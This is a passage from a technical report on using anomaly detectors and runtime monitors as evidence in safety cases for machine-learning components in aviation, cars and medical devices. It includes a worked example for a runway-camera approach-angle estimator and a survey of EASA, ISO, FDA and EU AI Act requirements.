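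Both proofs apply to the recorded inputs, so they don't cover an altitude sensor that reports a plausible but wrong value. They also don't cover a missing parameter that causes two situations with the same inputs to have different correct answers. In that case, the assumed limit on how fast the correct answer changes is false. Engineers still need cross-checks and a complete domain, but they no longer have to estimate how often the model fails inside A.

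For camera images, the main difficulty is specifying what to prove. Verification tools can analyse large image classifiers, but usually for small changes to the pixels of a given photograph. In 2022, the annual competition for such tools included problems of this type for a classifier with about 138 million parameters. Proving that a network finds the runway in every clear image taken from inside the landing cone would require a mathematical description of all those images.

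To verify a network that guides a taxiing aircraft, Sydney Katz and colleagues trained an image generator controlled by a few numbers, connected it to the guidance network, and verified the two together. The proof covers every image that the generator can produce, but no others. In operation, a detector would have to decide whether each real image is close enough to a generated one, which is again the problem of recognising unfamiliar images.

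## Using detectors as evidence in a safety case

A detector that cannot bound every error on unseen inputs can still support a narrower claim about one component in a stated use. Developers make such claims in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Hodge and colleagues point out that the claims hold only for the specified operating domain, and that developers also need evidence that the system will stay safe in service. Detectors can help with both by checking the data during development and by flagging when the argument's assumptions no longer hold in operation.

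### An argument for one component

A hypothetical component estimates an aircraft's approach angle from the shape of the runway in a camera image and shows the estimate to the pilot. A monitor hides the estimate if the image looks unfamiliar or the estimate disagrees with satellite navigation. The pilot then relies on other instruments or abandons the approach.

The main claim is that a misleading display or a failed fallback endangers the aircraft in at most 1 in 10,000 approaches, or 100 per million. The developers divide this total among the possible causes.

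| Cause | Calculation per million approaches | Dangerous events |
|---|---|---|
| Missed errors in familiar conditions | 100 errors × 50% missed | 50 |
| Missed errors in unfamiliar conditions | 2,000 encounters × 50% wrong × 2% missed | 20 |
| Harm from the fallback | 12,000 alarms × 0.1% | 12 |
| Hardware faults and other causes | Reserve | 18 |

The main claim then rests on five sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible challenge |
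|---|---|---|
| The domain is complete | Expert review; a search for test errors that the listed parameters do not explain | The experts may have overlooked a parameter that the tests never varied |
| The training data is clean | A record of every flagged item; an estimate of the remaining errors | Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones |
| The model is accurate inside the domain | Tests on independent approaches with checked labels | Training and test images may share the same gaps |
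| Alarms come in time | Trials with each type of anomaly, including the delay | The trials cover only foreseen anomalies |
| The fallback is safe | Simulator trials with pilots; an analysis of common causes | Pilots in a trial expect something to fail |

The third sub-claim is easy to forget in an argument about detectors. If the model were wrong in 1 per cent of familiar approaches, there would be 5,000 dangerous events per million even with the other four sub-claims all true.

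The first sub-claim needs the most scrutiny because the others depend on it. Suppose the domain allows approach angles from 2° to 4° but omits runway slope. If a runway slopes upwards by 1°, an approach at 3° looks like one at 4° to a level runway. The image passes the domain check, and tests on level runways reveal no problem. The missing parameter weakens the evidence about the data, the model and the alarms, even though these are separate parts of the argument. The comparison with satellite navigation would reveal the error only if its tolerance is below 1°.

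An assessor should not accept a single completeness score as proof that the data covers the domain. *MLEAP*, the EASA project described earlier (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues), identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, but none of the methods it tested could isolate even a few of them.

Developers should also state which observations would disprove the argument. The calculation above assumes unfamiliar conditions in 1 of every 500 approaches. If the operator finds them in 12 of the first 1,000 approaches, the best estimate for missed errors in these conditions rises from 20 to 120 per million, which is more than the total allowed for all causes.

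### Making a vague requirement measurable

"The detector shall be robust" is not a useful requirement, because no test result could show that the detector fails it. A measurable version for the example could read as follows:

- In at least 98 per cent of encounters with each listed type of anomaly, the monitor removes the display within 2 seconds.
- The monitor removes the display in at most 1 per cent of nominal approaches.
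- Developers show both with 95 per cent confidence, using approaches that they did not use for training, calibration or tuning.

The first two percentages come from the risk calculation, and the 2 seconds come from the time a pilot needs to respond. The list of anomalies must also say how severe each one is, for example fog with visibility below 800 m. Otherwise testers could use only very dense fog, which is easy to detect.

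To meet the first requirement, the monitor has to detect 149 independent encounters of each type without a miss, or 235 out of 236. A monitor that misses one of 200 encounters has detected 99.5 per cent of them, but this is too few encounters to show the required 98 per cent with enough confidence. For the second requirement, developers need 299 nominal approaches without a false alarm.

The requirement does not cover types of anomaly missing from the list, and developers should state this as an assumption of the safety case.

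### The monitor's assurance level

In aviation, a function's design assurance level (DAL) determines how rigorously developers must build and check it. The level depends on the worst effect of a failure: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no effect.

The monitor's level depends on how much the safety case relies on it. If the system meets its target without the monitor, the monitor's level depends only on the harm its own alarms could cause. If the system needs the monitor to meet its target, the monitor has to share the level that the hazard requires. Under the ARP4754 guidelines for aircraft systems, developers can protect against a hazardous failure with two sufficiently independent functions, building either one to level B and the other to a lower level, or both to level C. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, similarly lets developers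 split a strict requirement between independent elements, so that most or all of the required rigour can apply to the monitor.

A monitor may need a higher assurance level than the function it protects. Suppose a network only advises the pilot on steering during taxiing, but its monitor can apply the brakes. Wrong advice may be a minor failure, but sudden braking during take-off would be much more serious. Developers can avoid this by disabling the monitor's access to the brakes before take-off, but they then have to assure the disabling mechanism.

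EASA restricts these options for learned components. It calls a learned model and the conventional software around it a machine-learning constituent. Under its anticipated means of compliance MOC SA-01-1, EASA will initially accept no items at level A or B inside a constituent. It also allows no reduction of assurance levels for items within a constituent, although different constituents can have different levels. A monitor that needs level B must therefore be outside the constituent and, for now, cannot use machine learning, which rules out an autoencoder but could allow a check against satellite navigation.

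The safety case needs evidence both that the detector's software is correct and that its score detects the relevant anomalies. A high assurance level does not make a detector more sensitive. A correctly programmed nearest-neighbour score can still miss half of the model's errors because those errors produce ordinary features.

A monitor can also fail unnoticed, because a broken monitor and a working one with nothing to detect both raise no alarm. If it fails once in 10,000 hours on average and mechanics test it every 500 hours, it is out of order about 2.5 per cent of the time, which already exceeds the 2 per cent miss rate allowed in the example. Testing it before every one-hour flight, for instance with a stored image that must trigger an alarm, reduces this downtime to 0.005 per cent.

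### EASA's current guidance

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning dates from March 2024. EASA can apply it to individual certification projects, although it is not binding. It contains numbered objectives and, for many of them, anticipated means of compliance (MOC), which are ways of meeting an objective that EASA expects to accept.

| Clause | What it asks of the applicant |
|---|---|
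| Objective DA-03 and its MOC | Define the domain's parameters; detect and remove inliers, detect and manage novelties, and define outliers so that they can be detected and managed |
| Objective DA-04 | Set requirements for data quality, including accuracy, origin, completeness and representativeness |
| MOC DM-04 | Identify outliers and decide whether to keep, cap or remove them |
| Objective DM-07 and its MOC | Verify the data; look for sensor, sampling, labelling and cleaning errors; make every operation on the data traceable and reproducible |
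| Objective EXP-04 | Provide an indication of confidence in the output |
| Objectives EXP-05 to EXP-07 | Monitor whether inputs, outputs and confidence stay within their specified limits |
| Objectives EXP-08 and EXP-09 | Record the monitoring results and the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards |
| Objectives SA-02 and SA-03 | Decide what to record for continuing safety assessment, with metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods |

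Capping an outlier can turn it into an inlier. If developers record a take-off at Mach 0.45 as Mach 0.40 because the domain ends there, they replace a correct value outside the domain with a false one on its boundary. Filling a gap with the average, another option in MOC DM-04, can also create a plausible but wrong record. In MOC DM-07-3, EASA acknowledges that cleaning can damage data by listing the removal of "presupposed outliers" as a source of error.

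Objective EXP-05 covers both the range and the distribution of the inputs. A single approach at 4° may be within range, but if every approach in a week is at 4°, the distribution has changed. Applicants therefore need one check on each input and another on data collected over time. The monitoring objectives set no maximum miss rate or false alarm rate, so applicants have to derive these limits from their own safety assessment.

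Under EASA's MOC SA-01-3, the constituent should keep delivering its intended behaviour when an input leaves the model's domain, for example by switching to another function. When an input leaves the domain of the whole system, the system can no longer perform its intended function, so alerts and procedures have to keep the operation safe.

The monitoring objectives apply again after a change. If developers only move an approved model to new hardware, EASA expects no new data collection or cleaning, but Objectives EXP-04 to EXP-09 still apply. Different hardware can change the monitor's timing or slightly alter the features it uses, so a threshold set on the old hardware may no longer be suitable.

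### EASA's proposed rules

EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment NPA 2025-07, the next step towards formal rules, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, based on the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA published it on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). It is still a proposal, so it does not yet bind applicants.

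Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reported that the consultation was due to close in February 2026 and that EASA planned a second proposal that year to put the framework into use. EASA intends to amend rules including those on aircrew, air traffic management and aerodromes. At the end of May 2026, EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* did not list the second AI proposal, and its first entry was an April proposal on aerodromes.

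EASA (2026) also invited comments on a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper until 12 August 2026. Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Without a pilot on board, a system cannot hand over control in the cockpit after an alarm, so the safety case has to rely more on automatic fallbacks.

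### ED-324 and the limit at level C

EUROCAE (2026) describes the joint industry standard ED-324, or ARP6983, as the first international standard of its kind. It was due in June 2026, but in October 2026 EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments.

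SAE International and EUROCAE limited the first issue to non-adaptive, supervised machine learning up to level C. Non-adaptive models do not learn in service, so the test evidence still applies to the software that flies. Supervised models learn from labelled examples, so on a plain reading the limit excludes learned detectors such as autoencoders and density models, which usually train on unlabelled nominal data. EASA's Issue 02 does cover unsupervised learning.

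The limit at level C excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Applicants first assess the possible effects of a failure and cannot use the standard if the assessed level is above C. The committee chose this limit to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. EASA justifies its own limit similarly, citing a lack of operational experience and of accepted methods for the most critical applications.

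The limit also makes the evidence easier to collect. For large aeroplanes, guidance allows a major failure at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. Proving this directly would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, compared with the 30 million calculated earlier for a target typical of hazardous failures.

The two limits differ for ground-based air traffic systems, which use separate scales where lower numbers are stricter. The draft standard extends to software assurance level (SWAL) 2 and assurance level (AL) 3. EASA's Issue 02 initially excludes both levels, so developers could follow the standard for such a system and still not obtain EASA's approval.

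### Road vehicles

Carmakers use different standards for anomalies with different causes. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a scaling error in the software, and therefore many inliers in operation. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a fault, either because the specification is incomplete, as with a novelty, or because the system performs poorly in certain conditions, as when a camera cannot recognise pedestrians in fog.

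Developers who follow ISO 21448 look for conditions that can trigger hazardous behaviour (clause 7), test known and unknown scenarios (clauses 10 and 11), and monitor the vehicle in service (clause 13). A detector can support this monitoring by collecting unusual scenes for review. It cannot show that developers have found all hazardous scenarios, because a hazardous scene that raises no alarm may never reach the reviewers.

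ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts both standards to AI. Clause 11 covers data, including dataset requirements and the analysis of dataset weaknesses, and clause 14 covers measures during operation. Developers can use clause 8, on assurance arguments, to organise a case like the one above. These standards leave developers to choose a detector and justify its threshold for their own vehicle.

### Medical devices

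The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers describe how they collected, cleaned and labelled their data, and how well the data represents the intended patients. It also recommends plans for monitoring performance after release, because patients, scanners and clinical practice can change. Like EASA's concept paper, the guidance is not binding.

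The FDA is more open than EASA to changes to a system in service. Under Issue 02, EASA does not accept models that continue to learn in operation. The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans, first issued in final form in December 2024, lets manufacturers get specified changes approved in advance, including some that the software makes automatically. The plan describes each change, the method for testing it and its possible effects. A manufacturer could use one to reset a detector's threshold when a hospital buys a new scanner.

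### The EU AI Act

Article 10(3) of the AI Act requires data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". This covers incorrect records, but it covers correct records from outside the domain only if they make the data less relevant. Article 15(4) requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backup plans as one way to achieve this. Article 15(5) adds measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to deceive the model. Under Article 14(4), the people who oversee a system must be able to detect and address anomalies.

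These duties do not apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the amended dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

For aircraft and road vehicles, the Act requires lawmakers to take its high-risk requirements into account when they write rules for these sectors, and does not apply Articles 10 and 15 to manufacturers directly. Article 108 sets this requirement for aviation, and EASA responded to it with NPA 2025-07.

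| Guidance or law | Anomalies in training data | Anomalies in operation |
|---|---|---|
| EASA, Issue 02 | Remove inliers; manage novelties and outliers | Monitor inputs, outputs and confidence; record the results |
| ISO 21448 | An annex offers guidance on machine learning | Look for triggering conditions; monitor vehicles in service |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Set requirements for datasets and analyse their weaknesses | Plan measures for the operating phase |
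| FDA guidance | Describe data collection, cleaning and representativeness | Plan performance monitoring |
| AI Act | Keep data as free of errors as possible | Build in resilience; enable people to detect anomalies |

EASA's guidance is the most specific about kinds of anomaly and is the only guidance in the table that uses the aviation categories. None of the five sets a maximum miss rate for detectors.

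### Published safety cases and approvals

At least one published safety case includes an OOD detector. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg et al., 2023) presents a complete safety case for the pedestrian-recognition component of an emergency braking system. A neural network detects pedestrians in the camera image, an autoencoder checks whether each detection resembles those in the training data, and the car does not brake for detections that fail this check.

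This detector is meant to prevent unnecessary braking, so a false alarm can stop the car from braking for a real pedestrian. A lower threshold could therefore make the system more dangerous. The safety case covers a research system in a simulator with a deliberately narrow operating domain, and no authority approved the system for road use.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a device with a simpler kind of detector, to examine photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Separate software checks properties such as focus and exposure, and the operator takes another photograph if the quality is too low. In the trial that supported the authorisation, the system gave a result for 96.1 per cent of participants and detected 87.2 per cent of those with the disease. However, a sharp photograph of a different eye disease can pass the quality check.

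No aviation authority is known to have published an approval that relied on an OOD detector. The examples in EASA's concept paper, including a taxiing system developed with Boeing, are demonstrations that apply only part of the guidance. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify such technology with confidence.
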